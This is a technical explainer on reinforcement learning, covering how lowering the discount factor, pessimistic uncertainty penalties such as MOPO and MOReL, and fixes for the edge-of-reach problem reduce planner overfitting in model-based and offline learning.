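An engineer doesn't know the real problem, so the best discount factor has to be estimated from data. Jiang and colleagues suggest three-fold cross-validation. The engineer splits the recorded transitions into three parts, builds one model from two of them and a second model from the third, plans in the first model with each candidate factor, and scores the resulting policies in the second model with the true factor. The engineer repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring, then picks the factor with the highest average score. On 10,000 random problems, this method came close to the best of three fixed factors (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) at every amount of data, while no single fixed factor was best at every amount.

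The scores are biased, however. A policy's value is a nonlinear function of the estimated probabilities, so the estimated values can be wrong on average even if the probabilities are right on average. Jiang and colleagues warn that a myopic policy may look good in a model built from a small validation set because the model contains too little randomness. For example, an action that appears only once in the set seems to always have the same outcome.

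Cross-validation also cannot add information that the data doesn't contain. In the example with actions A and B, each part would hold one try of B. If B gave a reward once, the procedure would favour factors of 0.4 or less and the planner would pick A. If B gave a reward twice, it would favour factors above 0.4 and the planner would pick B. A fixed factor of 0.5 leads to the same choices, so the agent would still miss the good version of B about 65 per cent of the time.

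### Problems that forgive a short horizon

In random problems like these, each action can lead to half of all the states, so after a few steps the agent's state depends very little on its first actions. A planner that ignores distant rewards therefore loses little, because it could hardly have influenced them. In the delivery robot's building, however, the turn the robot takes at the junction determines where it will be ten steps later.

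How much a short horizon costs when the model is perfect is the subject of a later paper. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of a problem that limit this cost. One of their bounds uses two such features. The first, d, is the largest share of next-state probability that the agent can shift by changing its action, from 0 to 1. The second, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states, under the best policy for the planning factor. The loss from the short horizon is at most

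dκ(γ − β)/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − d))).

If d = 0, actions have no effect on what happens next, and a planner that considers only the immediate reward is optimal. If d = 1 and κ has its largest possible value, R/(1 − β), the formula gives the same limit on the loss from the shorter horizon as the 2015 bound. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.9, this limit is 90. It drops to about 9 if the agent can shift at most half of the probability and no two states differ in value by more than 1.

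In another set of random problems, a lower discount factor helped more when the influence of the starting state faded slowly. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, adjusted 1,000 random problems so that this influence faded at a chosen speed, then estimated the value of a fixed policy in each from two trajectories of 50 steps. When the influence fades slowly, two short trajectories cover less of the state space, so the estimates are noisier and a lower factor can improve them more. Slow fading therefore increases both the harm done by a short horizon and the errors it protects against. The test measured only the accuracy of the estimated values, not the quality of decisions.

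Amit and colleagues also found that a lower discount factor helped less when the data covered the states unevenly. Recorded data is usually uneven in practice, because the agent that collected it visited some places much more often than others. They then trained simulated robots to move, using a method that learns values directly from experience without a world model, and scored them on undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps of experience, factors around 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower factors generally did better, although this varied widely between tasks.

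### The forerunner: Tetris

*Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, by Petrik and Scherrer (2008), had already shown the benefit of a lower factor outside randomly generated problems. They trained a program to play Tetris, in which a player earns a point for each completed line. A line is worth the same whenever the player completes it, so the natural discount factor is 1. Their program completed about 4,000 lines per game with that factor and a little more than 20,000 with factors between 0.84 and 0.88. The best earlier programs of the same type completed about 6,000.

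The program had exact rules. Its errors came from the value function, which was too simple to represent the true value of every arrangement of blocks. More data would not remove such errors, so the best planning discount factor might stay below 1 however long the program trained.

Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into an approximation error and a discount error, which has the same formula as the horizon cost above. The standard bound on the approximation error is proportional to β/(1 − β)³, so it falls quickly as β decreases. In their example with a true discount factor of 0.9, a planning factor of about 0.8 gives the lowest total.

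They did not accept this as the full explanation because the standard error bounds are much too loose. They showed that, for any fixed problem, the true approximation error grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − β), and that at a discount factor of 0.999 the standard bound may overstate it a thousandfold. If both errors grow at the same rate, lowering the discount factor might not reduce the total error.

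Petrik and Scherrer's alternative explanation was that rewards in Tetris are sparse. A line takes 10 squares and a piece has four, so a player can complete at most one line every 2.5 moves on average, while the approximation introduces an error at every move. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.89 shortens the effective horizon by 91 steps but removes fewer than 37 rewards' worth of value. The argument still requires a large approximation error. With a true factor of 0.99, they calculated that lowering it by 0.1 or more should help if the error is at least 40 per cent of the value of earning a reward at every step. They describe their bounds as generally quite loose and recommend using theory to suggest a lower factor, then testing nearby values experimentally.

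### Other ways to restrict a planner

If a lower factor helps by limiting the policies a planner can choose, other ways of limiting them should help too. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting* proves a general version of the two-part bound for any restricted set of policies. The planning loss is at most the loss of the best policy in the set, plus twice the model's largest error in estimating the value of any policy in the set. Enlarging the set can reduce the loss of its best policy, but it can also add policies for which the model's value estimates are less accurate.

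One of its experiments first repeated the test on random problems. Intermediate discount factors again worked best, and the best factor rose with the amount of data. The experiment then kept the full horizon and had the planner assume that the agent would take a random action with probability ε. A plan that depends on a precise sequence of actions loses much of its value under this assumption. The results were almost a mirror image of those for discounting, with the best ε falling as the amount of data grew.

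Planning for random actions also has almost the same worst-case loss, Rε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))), as lowering the discount factor to γ(1 − ε). With γ = 0.99, planning for a random action one time in ten has about the same worst-case loss as planning with a factor of 0.89. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting* suggests that this is because random actions make later states harder to predict, so those states carry less weight.

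A third experiment varied the size of the policy network without shortening the planning horizon. It used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently. A neural network learned a model of the simulation from 40,000 recorded episodes, and the planner trained the policy networks inside that model. Larger networks scored better in the model, but performance in the real simulation declined once a network had more than about 250 hidden units. An engineer can therefore limit overfitting by restricting the size of the policy network, without making the agent short-sighted.

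A lower discount factor, random actions and a small network share a weakness because each applies the same restriction in every state, however accurate the model is there. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting* suggests that future planners could consider more complex policies in states where the model is more accurate.

### Planning with an incomplete view

The analyses so far assume that the agent always knows its state, but many real agents don't, like the drone controller that cannot read its battery level. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) asked in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* whether seeing only part of the state makes a short horizon more attractive.

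They began with a new bound for agents that do know their state. For every problem with a finite number of states and actions, there is a discount factor above which the best policy no longer changes, called the Blackwell discount factor. Lefebvre and Durand use it, written g here, in place of the true factor. They divide the planning loss into bias, the loss from the short horizon with a perfect model, and variance, the further loss from planning in an estimated model. The total is at most

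κ(g − β)/(1 − g) × [f(d₁) + f(d₂)] + e(1 − β)/(1 − g), where f(d) = d/(1 − g(1 − d)).

Here κ is the same difference in value between states as before, and e is the loss that the estimated model causes when β is also used for scoring. Both d₁ and d₂ measure how far a change of action can shift the next state. d₁ covers only the states where the best short-horizon policy differs from the best long-horizon one. d₂ covers only the states where the estimated model leads the planner to choose a different action than it would with a perfect model at the same horizon.

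d₁ is zero when β equals g, and d₂ and e fall towards zero as data accumulates. A problem in which states differ little in value therefore has smaller upper bounds on both bias and variance. Bias and variance do not simply trade off, since some problems are easier at every horizon. Lefebvre and Durand showed that their bound is tighter than the 2015 one when the model is accurate enough, and in random problems this happened most often at planning discount factors close to 1. Calculating their bound requires the true model, so an engineer can use it only as a guide.

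When an agent sees only part of the state, its actions provably never influence the next observation more than they influence the underlying state. Each observation groups several states together, and averaging over them evens out the differences between actions. The differences in value also shrink, provided the agent's policy still does well in the underlying states.

Lefebvre and Durand tested this on 10,000 random problems with ten states each. They merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one group, and the agent could not tell apart states in the same group. With fewer groups, the Blackwell factor tended to be lower, and a short horizon reduced performance less. With a single group, a discount factor of 0 was enough.

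The experiment measures loss against the best policy that the same agent could follow with the same view, so a small loss does not mean that the distant future matters less to an agent with poor sensors. An agent that cannot tell any states apart always sees the same thing, so it cannot use a longer plan to choose different actions in different states. If the delivery robot could not tell where it was in the building, it would lose little by using a short planning horizon, but the parcel would still be worth 2.71 to the company.

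The last experiment used Cartpole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. The researchers trained ten agents for each combination of five discount factors, from 0 to 0.98, and three levels of sensor noise, and tested every agent on 100 new starts. Without noise, the factor of 0.98 did best. With moderate noise, some lower factors did better than 0.98. With ten times as much noise, no agent learned the task.

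## What lowering the discount factor assumes about the world

A planner with a lowered discount factor chooses the same policy as one that keeps the true factor but assumes the agent's actions sometimes have no effect on what happens next. *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) proved this for problems with a finite number of states.

### A lottery at every step

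As before, γ is the true discount factor and β is the planning factor. Let ε = (γ − β)/γ, so β = (1 − ε)γ. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 gives ε = 1/11, or about 0.09.

In the altered world, each action has a 1 − ε probability of having the effect that the learned model predicts. Otherwise, the next state comes from a fixed probability distribution that doesn't depend on the agent's current state or action.

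Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. In the altered world,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − ε) × (average value of the next state in the learned model) + γε × (average value of the state the lottery picks).

The last term doesn't depend on s or a, so it is a constant, c. Because γ(1 − ε) = β, the rest of the equation is what a planner with factor β solves in the learned model. The planner in the altered world therefore solves the same problem with a bonus of c on every step. This bonus adds c/(1 − β) to all values under every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

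The lottery has to apply everywhere, even after the agent has finished its task. Otherwise the agent could gain or lose the bonus by finishing early, and the two planners might produce different plans.

The delivery robot's parcel, worth 3 after ten steps, has the same discounted value in both calculations. A planning factor of 0.9 gives 3 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.05. The true factor with the lottery gives 3 × 0.99¹⁰ × (10/11)¹⁰ = 1.05, where (10/11)¹⁰, or 39 per cent, is the chance that ten steps pass without a draw. A draw might bring the robot other rewards, but these are the same on average whether it set out with the letter or the parcel.

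### Influence that fades

In the altered world, future rewards keep their original weight, so a reward ten steps away still counts for 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent, of an immediate one. The agent's influence fades instead, although practitioners usually describe a lower factor as a way of ignoring delayed effects. The first draw comes after 11 steps on average, and from then on the agent's state no longer depends on anything it did before. The chance that an action still affects the agent's state 50 steps later is less than 1 per cent.

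The best policy is the same whatever odds the lottery gives each state. It could send the robot to a random room, always to the best state or always to the worst. Rathnam and colleagues also describe an older interpretation in which a draw ends the task, so no reward follows. The predicted values differ between these worlds, but the robot chooses the same actions in all of them. Someone who watched only those actions could not tell whether the planner gave future rewards less weight, assumed the task might end early or assumed a lottery might decide the next state.

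At β = 0, ε is 1 and the lottery picks every next state. The agent then only has to choose the action with the best immediate reward, a problem called a contextual bandit. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues note in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024) that designers of health apps, medical treatment policies and teaching software often plan with a factor of 0 or close to it when they have little data. This is harmless if the assumption is true, as in Lefebvre and Durand's example of a recommender system where the current recommendation doesn't affect the outcomes of future ones.

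Some problems do contain something like the lottery. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that maximise their average reward per step, without a discount factor. The Doeblin condition, a classical condition in this field, requires the next-state distributions for all states and actions to have at least a share w of their probability in common. Each pass of value iteration then multiplies the remaining error in the differences between states' values by at most 1 − w, much as a discount factor of 1 − w would.

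The delivery robot's building doesn't meet this condition, because robots at opposite ends of it cannot reach the same room in one step. Roger and colleagues use a weaker one, which requires a common share only after m steps of a known reference policy. They penalise the agent for departing from that policy. A stronger penalty can make learning converge faster, but it also moves the solution further from the best one.

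A problem mixes quickly if the agent's state soon depends very little on where it started. The 2016 bound by Jiang, Singh and Tewari implies that planning with a short horizon loses less value in such problems.

The lottery is close to the truth when mixing is fast but becomes less accurate as mixing slows. It is least accurate for actions whose effects don't fade, such as breaking the building's only lift. Lowering the discount factor can still help more when mixing is slow, because slow mixing also leaves more noise to suppress, and Amit and colleagues saw larger gains in that case. (One sentence in their discussion of related work suggests the opposite, but their results and conclusion both support larger gains under slow mixing.)

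### Planning for the worst case

Since the lottery's odds don't matter, we can assume they are as bad as possible. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses this to connect a lower discount factor with pessimism, which means choosing a policy that does well even if the model is wrong in the most harmful way.

Lowering the discount factor from γ to (1 − ε)γ gives the same policy as choosing the one with the best worst-case value when a share 1 − ε of each next-state distribution follows the learned model and the remaining share ε is arbitrary. In the worst case, the whole share ε goes to the state with the lowest value. That state is the same whatever the agent does, so it adds a constant to every step and doesn't change which policy is best. If m is the lowest value of any state under the lower factor, the worst-case value of each state is its value under that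 factor plus γεm/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99 and the lower factor is 0.9, this addition is 9m.

But an optimistic planner would pick the same policy, because putting the share ε on the state with the highest value also adds a constant. The equivalence alone is therefore a weak reason to call a lower factor cautious. A lower factor discounts delayed harms as much as delayed gains. For example, suppose an action gives a reward of 1 now and has a 30 per cent chance of giving −5 at the next step. Its expected value is −0.49 at a factor of 0.99 and +0.25 at a factor of 0.5, so only the planner with the lower factor would prefer it to doing nothing.

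The same paper proves a guarantee for lowering the discount factor with no other safeguard. If the agent has N recorded transitions that cover the best policy's behaviour well enough, and ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, the upper limit on the planning loss shrinks at about the same rate. The guarantee isn't useful for small data sets, where the formula for ε could give a value above 1.

### Where a lower factor helped in recorded data

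In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything new, so most methods include a safeguard against actions that the recordings don't cover. *On the Role of Discount Factor* reports that when data is scarce or patchy, a lower discount factor reduces overfitting in methods that already have a safeguard, and that it can replace the safeguard when data is plentiful and covers the problem well.

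The first tests used random problems with 900 states and ten actions, and at least half of the state-action pairs were missing from the agent's data. One algorithm considered only the actions it classified as being in the data. A lower discount factor reduced the error in its value estimates, and the best factor fell as the classification became less accurate. An algorithm with no safeguard also made smaller errors with a lower factor, especially when the data covered fewer pairs. These tests measured the accuracy of the value estimates, not the quality of the resulting decisions.

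Other tests used D4RL, a public collection of recordings of simulated robots. The training data were 50 recordings of a moderately good controller, plus up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table gives the scores of TD3+BC, which keeps its policy close to the recorded actions as a safeguard. Scores run roughly from 0 to 100.

| Simulated robot | Random recordings added | Score at 0.99 | Score at 0.95 |
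|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper | 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Half-cheetah | 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

The lower discount factor reduced the walker's score by about ten points when the data was clean, but it prevented a collapse when the data was noisy. It made almost no difference to the half-cheetah. Each score averages only three training runs, but the differences for the noisy walker and hopper are far larger than the variation between runs.

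One of the other methods, COMBO, also trains on rollouts from a learned world model. Lowering the discount factor raised its score even without random recordings, from 26.1 to 65.5 on the walker and from 1.5 to 53.5 on the hopper, but slightly reduced it on the half-cheetah. The suggested explanation is that a model learned from limited data generates noisy rollouts, so COMBO's training data is noisy even when the recordings are not.

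One experiment in the paper tested whether a lower discount factor could replace a safeguard, using an ordinary learning algorithm on recordings of an expert controlling a simulated robotic hand. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score from 3.6 to 97.1 for handling a pen and from 65.5 to 100.6 for using a hammer. A factor of 0.9 raised it from 2.2 to 106.4 for opening a door. For moving an object, the fourth task, the score stayed below 1 at both the higher and the lower factor. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of discounting, because the algorithm also used a group of 50 value networks, and the paper lists such groups among existing safeguards.

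The best factor also tended to be higher when TD3+BC's own safeguard was stronger, which suggests that the safeguard and a lower factor partly do the same job. A lower factor alone still did worse than the best offline methods. The paper attributes this to the factor being coarse, since one number affects every state and action.

### The same share of doubt everywhere

Rathnam and colleagues made this coarseness precise with a standard statistical device. An engineer who has little data can add a prior, a set of imaginary observations that represent what seemed likely beforehand. If the agent has tried an action n times in a state and the engineer adds k imaginary tries, the imaginary tries have a weight of k/(n + k) in the resulting estimate, which shrinks as n grows.

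A lower discount factor gives the lottery the same share, ε, in every state and for every action. For k/(n + k) to equal ε everywhere, k has to grow with n:

k = n(γ − β)/β.

With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.9, k = n/10, so a state-action pair with 1,000 real tries gets 100 imaginary ones, and a pair with 10 real tries gets one. The table compares this with a prior that adds 10 imaginary tries to every pair.

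| Real tries | Imaginary tries implied by a factor of 0.9 | Lottery's share at 0.9 | Lottery's share with a fixed prior of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 1% |

A lower discount factor distorts well-known and unfamiliar actions by the same proportion, although a sensible prior would have almost no effect on an action that the agent has tried 1,000 times.

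A similar result holds for agents that learn values directly from experience, without a world model. In temporal-difference learning, an agent that moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r adjusts its estimate V(s) towards r + βV(s′). Amit and colleagues rewrote the difference that drives this adjustment:

r + βV(s′) − V(s) = (β/γ) × [(γ/β)r + γV(s′) − V(s) − ((γ − β)/β)V(s)].

The right-hand side is an adjustment at the true discount factor, with slightly larger rewards, a slightly smaller step and a new final term. This term pulls V(s) towards zero in proportion to the size of V(s), exactly as a penalty of λV(s)² would if λ = (γ − β)/(2β). Penalising large estimates makes the values of different states more alike, which can suppress differences caused only by noise.

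The ratio (γ − β)/β, which is 0.1 here, is also the number of imaginary tries per real one. The penalty applies once for every visit in the data, so frequently visited states receive most of it and unvisited states receive none. Amit and colleagues predicted from this that a lower discount factor would help less when the data covers the states unevenly, and it did. But an ordinary penalty that ignores visits also became less effective on uneven data, so the link to visits may not fully explain the result.

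### Tests on uneven data

*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) earlier proved the theorem for a lottery with equal odds for every state. It also predicted the problem with uneven data, but its tests of that prediction were inconclusive.

In their 2023 paper, Rathnam and colleagues tested the prediction again, first on random problems with 10 states and two actions like those of Jiang and colleagues. When the data contained the same number of tries for every pair of state and action, a lower factor and a prior with equal odds led to identical losses, as the theorem requires. They then chose the state and action for each observation at random, so some pairs happened to get more tries than others. A prior that added the same number of imaginary tries to every pair did better than a lower factor for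 most strengths. It also did better in two other small environments, including River Swim, where an agent can drift left to a small reward or swim right against the current to a larger one.

The 2024 paper repeated the comparison with 5,000 data sets per environment. The fixed prior did better again on the random problems and River Swim, but the two methods were about equal on a four-by-four grid. The data was only slightly uneven in all these tests, so the tests may understate the problem for real recordings.

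The other half of the assumption, that the lottery is the same for every action, is also a poor fit for River Swim. Replacing the lottery with a prior in which one action always moves the agent left and the other always moves it right gave a lower loss than either general method. An engineer who knows roughly what each action does can build that knowledge into a prior but not into a discount factor.

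### Setting the doubt separately for each action

Rathnam and colleagues' remedy chooses a separate ε for each state-action pair. The estimate for a pair mixes the observed frequencies with a lottery that gives each of the N states the same odds. If p is the true probability of a given next state, the expected squared error of the mixed estimate, summed over next states, is

(1 − ε)² × Σp(1 − p)/n + ε² × Σ(1/N − p)².

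The first part comes from having only n observations, and the second from mixing in a lottery that doesn't match the real odds. The error is smallest when

ε = K/(K + n), where K = Σp(1 − p) / Σ(1/N − p)².

K therefore works like a number of imaginary tries that doesn't grow with the data. It is zero if the action always has the same result and large if the result is close to random. For the fire door that opens one time in four, in a building with ten states, K is about 0.7, so the lottery's share is 42 per cent after one try, 7 per cent after ten and less than 0.1 per cent after 1,000.

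The formula requires the true probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. If the robot has tried the door once and found it open, the observed frequency is 100 per cent, so K is zero and the remedy does nothing, even though the robot needs it most when it has so little data. Rathnam and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by drawing many sets of probabilities that were plausible given the data and choosing the ε with the smallest error across all of them.

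In the small environments, this method did better than a lower factor and about as well as the fixed prior or better. The experiments also included a simulator of a slow-growing brain tumour, in which a planner decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. A lower factor and a fixed prior performed similarly there, but either did much worse when its strength was badly chosen. This method came close to the best results of both without any tuning.

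The remedy minimises the error in the model, but a more accurate model doesn't always lead to a better policy. In River Swim, a large overestimate of the chance of moving right still leads the agent to the correct policy, while a smaller underestimate can lead it to the wrong one. A version for agents without a world model did worse than a single fixed setting because it tended to push ε to 0 or 1.

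Giving each state-action pair its own discount factor also wouldn't have the same effect. The theorem's proof relies on the lottery adding the same constant everywhere, which it no longer does if ε varies. Separate discount factors would push the values of unfamiliar actions towards zero, whereas the remedy pushes them towards the average value of all states. This can raise values as well as lower them, so the remedy isn't a form of pessimism, unlike methods that penalise uncertainty directly.

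### A uniform kind of humility

Lowering the discount factor treats the agent's control over the future as less certain, and equally so in every situation. Suppose the robot can fetch one of two parcels, each worth 3 and ten steps away. The first is at the end of a corridor where each step has gone as predicted 1,000 times. The second is behind the fire door, which the robot has tried once and found open, and the other nine steps are familiar. The estimated model treats both routes as certain, so a planner with a single discount factor values the parcels equally, at 1.05 with a factor of 0.9 and 0.32 with a factor of 0.8. It therefore prefers either both parcels to the letter or neither.

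Suppose the planner keeps the true factor of 0.99, adds ten imaginary tries to every action and assumes that each of these tries ends the errand without a reward. It values the first parcel at 2.46 and the second at 0.23, so it fetches the first and would choose the letter over the second. Both choices are right, since the true values are 2.71 and 0.68.

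## Penalising uncertainty instead of cutting the horizon

A planner can tell the two parcels apart if it has a measure of how well it knows each action. Many methods get one by training several copies of the world model on the same recordings, each from a different random start, and comparing their predictions. Where the agent has plenty of data, the copies learn to predict much the same thing. Elsewhere nothing makes them agree, and they usually don't. The planner subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the predicted reward and then plans as if the reduced rewards were real:

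penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

In this formula, r(s, a) is the predicted reward for taking action a in state s, u(s, a) is the uncertainty about that action, and λ is a weight the engineer chooses. The deduction λu(s, a) is the uncertainty penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from limited data, which the penalty should measure, from chance in the world. If a fire door opens one time in four, every copy of the model will predict about 25 per cent after 1,000 tries, so trying it carries almost no penalty. The expected reward already accounts for the 25 per cent chance.

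Suppose the robot's penalty for an action is 2/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried the action. The penalty is 0.06 for each step along the familiar corridor, which it has tried 1,000 times, and 2 for going through the fire door, which it has tried once. At the true discount factor of 0.99, the parcel at the end of the familiar corridor is worth 2.71 minus 0.60 in penalties, or 2.11. If the door is the last of the ten steps, the parcel behind it is worth only 0.34, and the letter is worth 0.94. The robot fetches the familiar parcel, and it would choose the letter over the parcel behind the door. If it had tried the door 100 times and the door had always opened, the parcel behind it would be worth 1.98.

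A stricter version of the idea drops the penalty and considers every model that fits the data. The planner chooses the policy π that achieves

max over π of [min over m in M of J(π, m)],

where M is the set of models that the data doesn't rule out and J(π, m) is the value of policy π in model m. After one try of the fire door, M still includes worlds in which the door hardly ever opens, so the parcel behind it has a worst-case value close to zero. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, describe reward penalties as a soft form of this rule. Lowering the discount factor is also a form of worst-case planning, but it applies the same doubt to every action.

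### MOPO, MOReL and pessimistic value iteration

Three methods from 2020 established this approach for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) calculated how large a penalty must be to guarantee that the planner never overrates a policy. The model's error in a policy's value is the discounted sum of its one-step errors along the policy's rollouts in the model. As in the simulation lemma, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, misplacing a share u of the next state's probability adds an error of at most γu/(1 − γ) at that step. A penalty of λu with λ = γ/(1 − γ) therefore cancels the largest possible error, so a policy's penalised value in the model is never above its true value.

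The planner then maximises a lower bound on the true value, which gives a guarantee for the policy it chooses. For every policy π,

true value of the chosen policy ≥ true value of π − 2λ × (total discounted uncertainty that π meets in the model).

If π is the policy that produced the recordings, it encounters little uncertainty, so the chosen policy should do about as well as π or better. The chosen policy can also do about as well as a policy that departs from the recordings, as long as the model remains accurate along that policy's path.

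At γ = 0.99 this λ is 99, so a model that misplaces 1 per cent of probability incurs a penalty of 0.99 at every step, almost all the reward available. The theoretical penalty is about as loose as the simulation lemma, and Yu and colleagues used a different one in practice. Each copy of their model predicts an average and a range for the next state, and their penalty is the largest standard deviation that any copy predicts, with λ tuned by hand. They say that this measure has no theoretical guarantee. It also reflects chance as well as ignorance, so it would penalise the fire door even after 1,000 tries. Later methods in the same style usually measure disagreement between copies.

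The penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets, compared with the same algorithm without it. The exception was the hopper dataset with recordings of an expert and a mediocre controller, where the score fell from 56.0 to 23.7. Yu and colleagues also gave the agent recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead and rewarded it for running at an angle of 30 degrees. The penalised agent could still improve on the recorded behaviour, scoring 2,531 against 2,312 for the best recorded run. The agent without a penalty scored 14.

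*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead sets a threshold on model disagreement. It trains four copies of the model and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this distance exceeds the threshold, the planner treats the action as unknown and assumes that it leads to HALT, a state that the agent can never leave and that gives a large negative reward at every step. Known actions keep their ordinary rewards. Unlike a MOPO agent, which may take an uncertain step if the gain beyond it is large enough, a MOReL agent plans as if any step over the threshold ends the task.

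The loss from this caution depends on when the best policy would first take an unknown action. If that happens after T steps, the bound on the loss scales with γᵀ. At γ = 0.99, γᵀ is 0.90 for an unknown action ten steps away and 0.13 for one 200 steps away. Caution about the distant future therefore loses little reward, even though the planner keeps the true discount factor.

Kidambi and colleagues also tried planning in the learned model with no safeguard. This did about as well as earlier methods at first, but on three of the four simulated robots performance could collapse after a few hundred more rounds of training, which they attribute to exploitation of the model's errors. Learning stayed stable with the HALT state, but the results still depended heavily on the quality of the recordings. When the data came from an untrained random policy instead of a partly trained one, the hopper's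 score fell from 3,642 to 2,354 and the half-cheetah's from 6,028 to 2,698.

Pessimistic value iteration, which Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, introduced, applies the penalty while calculating values backwards from the last step. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update for each state and action as

estimated value = estimated reward + estimated average value of the next state − Γ(s, a),

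where the penalty Γ is large enough to cover the estimation error with high probability. An agent that can experiment often adds a bonus of the same form, so that it tries unfamiliar actions and learns from them. An agent that has only recordings cannot learn from a mistake, and Jin and colleagues reverse the sign.

Jin and colleagues separate two ways in which recordings can mislead a planner. The recordings may not cover what the best policy would do, and no algorithm can make up for that. Or an action that the best policy would not take may have been tried only a few times and done well by luck, like the ten fire doors that happened to open on their only try. They call this second problem spurious correlation and proved that a large enough penalty removes it, so the remaining loss depends only on how well the data covers the best policy. For a class of problems with a linear structure,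 no other method can do much better in the worst case.

Newer methods have overtaken MOPO and MOReL, mostly by improving what the penalty measures. MOBILE (2023) penalises uncertainty about the value of the next state. This matters because a model may be unsure of something irrelevant, such as whether the corridor lights will be on. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both MOPO and MOBILE as variants of pessimistic value iteration. In the comparison by Ni and colleagues on 12 D4RL data sets, MOPO averaged 70.3, MOBILE 80.0 and the more recent VIPO 83.6. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) still used an adapted version of MOPO to train controllers for real robots from recordings.

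### Where cutting rollouts goes wrong

In practice most of these methods also shorten the rollout. They build on MBPO, which starts short simulated branches from recorded states. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which introduced MBPO, separates two sources of error. The recorded states come from an older policy, so the current policy might not reach them, and the model's errors accumulate along each branch. Short branches limit the model's errors, but the agent has to learn its terminal value from the same branches.

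Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the exact simulator and left the rest of the procedure unchanged, including the short rollouts. Copies of an exact model make the same predictions, so the penalty became zero. If model error were the only problem, the scores should have risen.

| Simulated robot | Recorded behaviour | Score with learned model and penalty (MOBILE) | Score with exact model |
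|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah | Mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper | Medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | Mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper | Medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker | Medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker | Mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker | Medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

The cause is that some states are reachable only on the last step of a rollout. Suppose the delivery robot trains on five-step rollouts, and a storeroom is exactly five steps from the nearest recorded position. Every rollout that reaches the storeroom ends there, so the robot never simulates an action inside it. The storeroom's estimated value stays at whatever the neural network happened to produce, yet the robot uses it to update the values of all the states along the way. Some of these uncorrected values are far too high,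 and because the policy is trained to seek high values, it steers the robot toward those states. Sims and colleagues call this the edge-of-reach problem.

In one of Sims and colleagues' tests on the walker, the estimated values grew beyond 10¹⁰, although the simulated rewards were only about 4 per step. Rewards would have to be around 10⁸ to justify such values, so an over-optimistic model could not explain them. They found more direct evidence in a simple test problem, where an agent moved around a plane in episodes of 30 steps and trained on exact rollouts of ten steps. Performance improved at first, but then the policy began to aim at places it had never simulated, and eventually it ignored the real rewards entirely. When they supplied the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4 per cent of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

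In practice, the agent doesn't know the correct values, so RAVL instead trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates. The functions tend to disagree about states whose values the agent has never updated, so the minimum is low there. With the exact simulator, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine data sets in the table.

Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties on model uncertainty had mostly been correcting the edge-of-reach problem by accident, since models tend to be less certain far from the recordings, where the uncorrected states also are. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value functions was only moderate (0.27 to 0.49 on three data sets), so the collapse with an exact model is stronger evidence. They also note that models of these benchmarks are already very accurate over short rollouts. Where the model is poor, an agent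 may need protection against both model error and the edge-of-reach problem.

The edge-of-reach problem arises when errors in a learned terminal value go uncorrected. A planner with a reliable terminal value doesn't have this problem, and a lower discount factor reduces it without removing it. Over five steps, discounting shrinks an error in the value at the cut-off to 95 per cent of its size when γ = 0.99 and to 59 per cent when γ = 0.9.

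### Averaging over plausible models

Ni and colleagues question whether an agent should plan for the worst case at all. It can instead weight the models by how plausible they are, given the data, and choose the policy with the best average value:

max over π of [average over m of J(π, m)].

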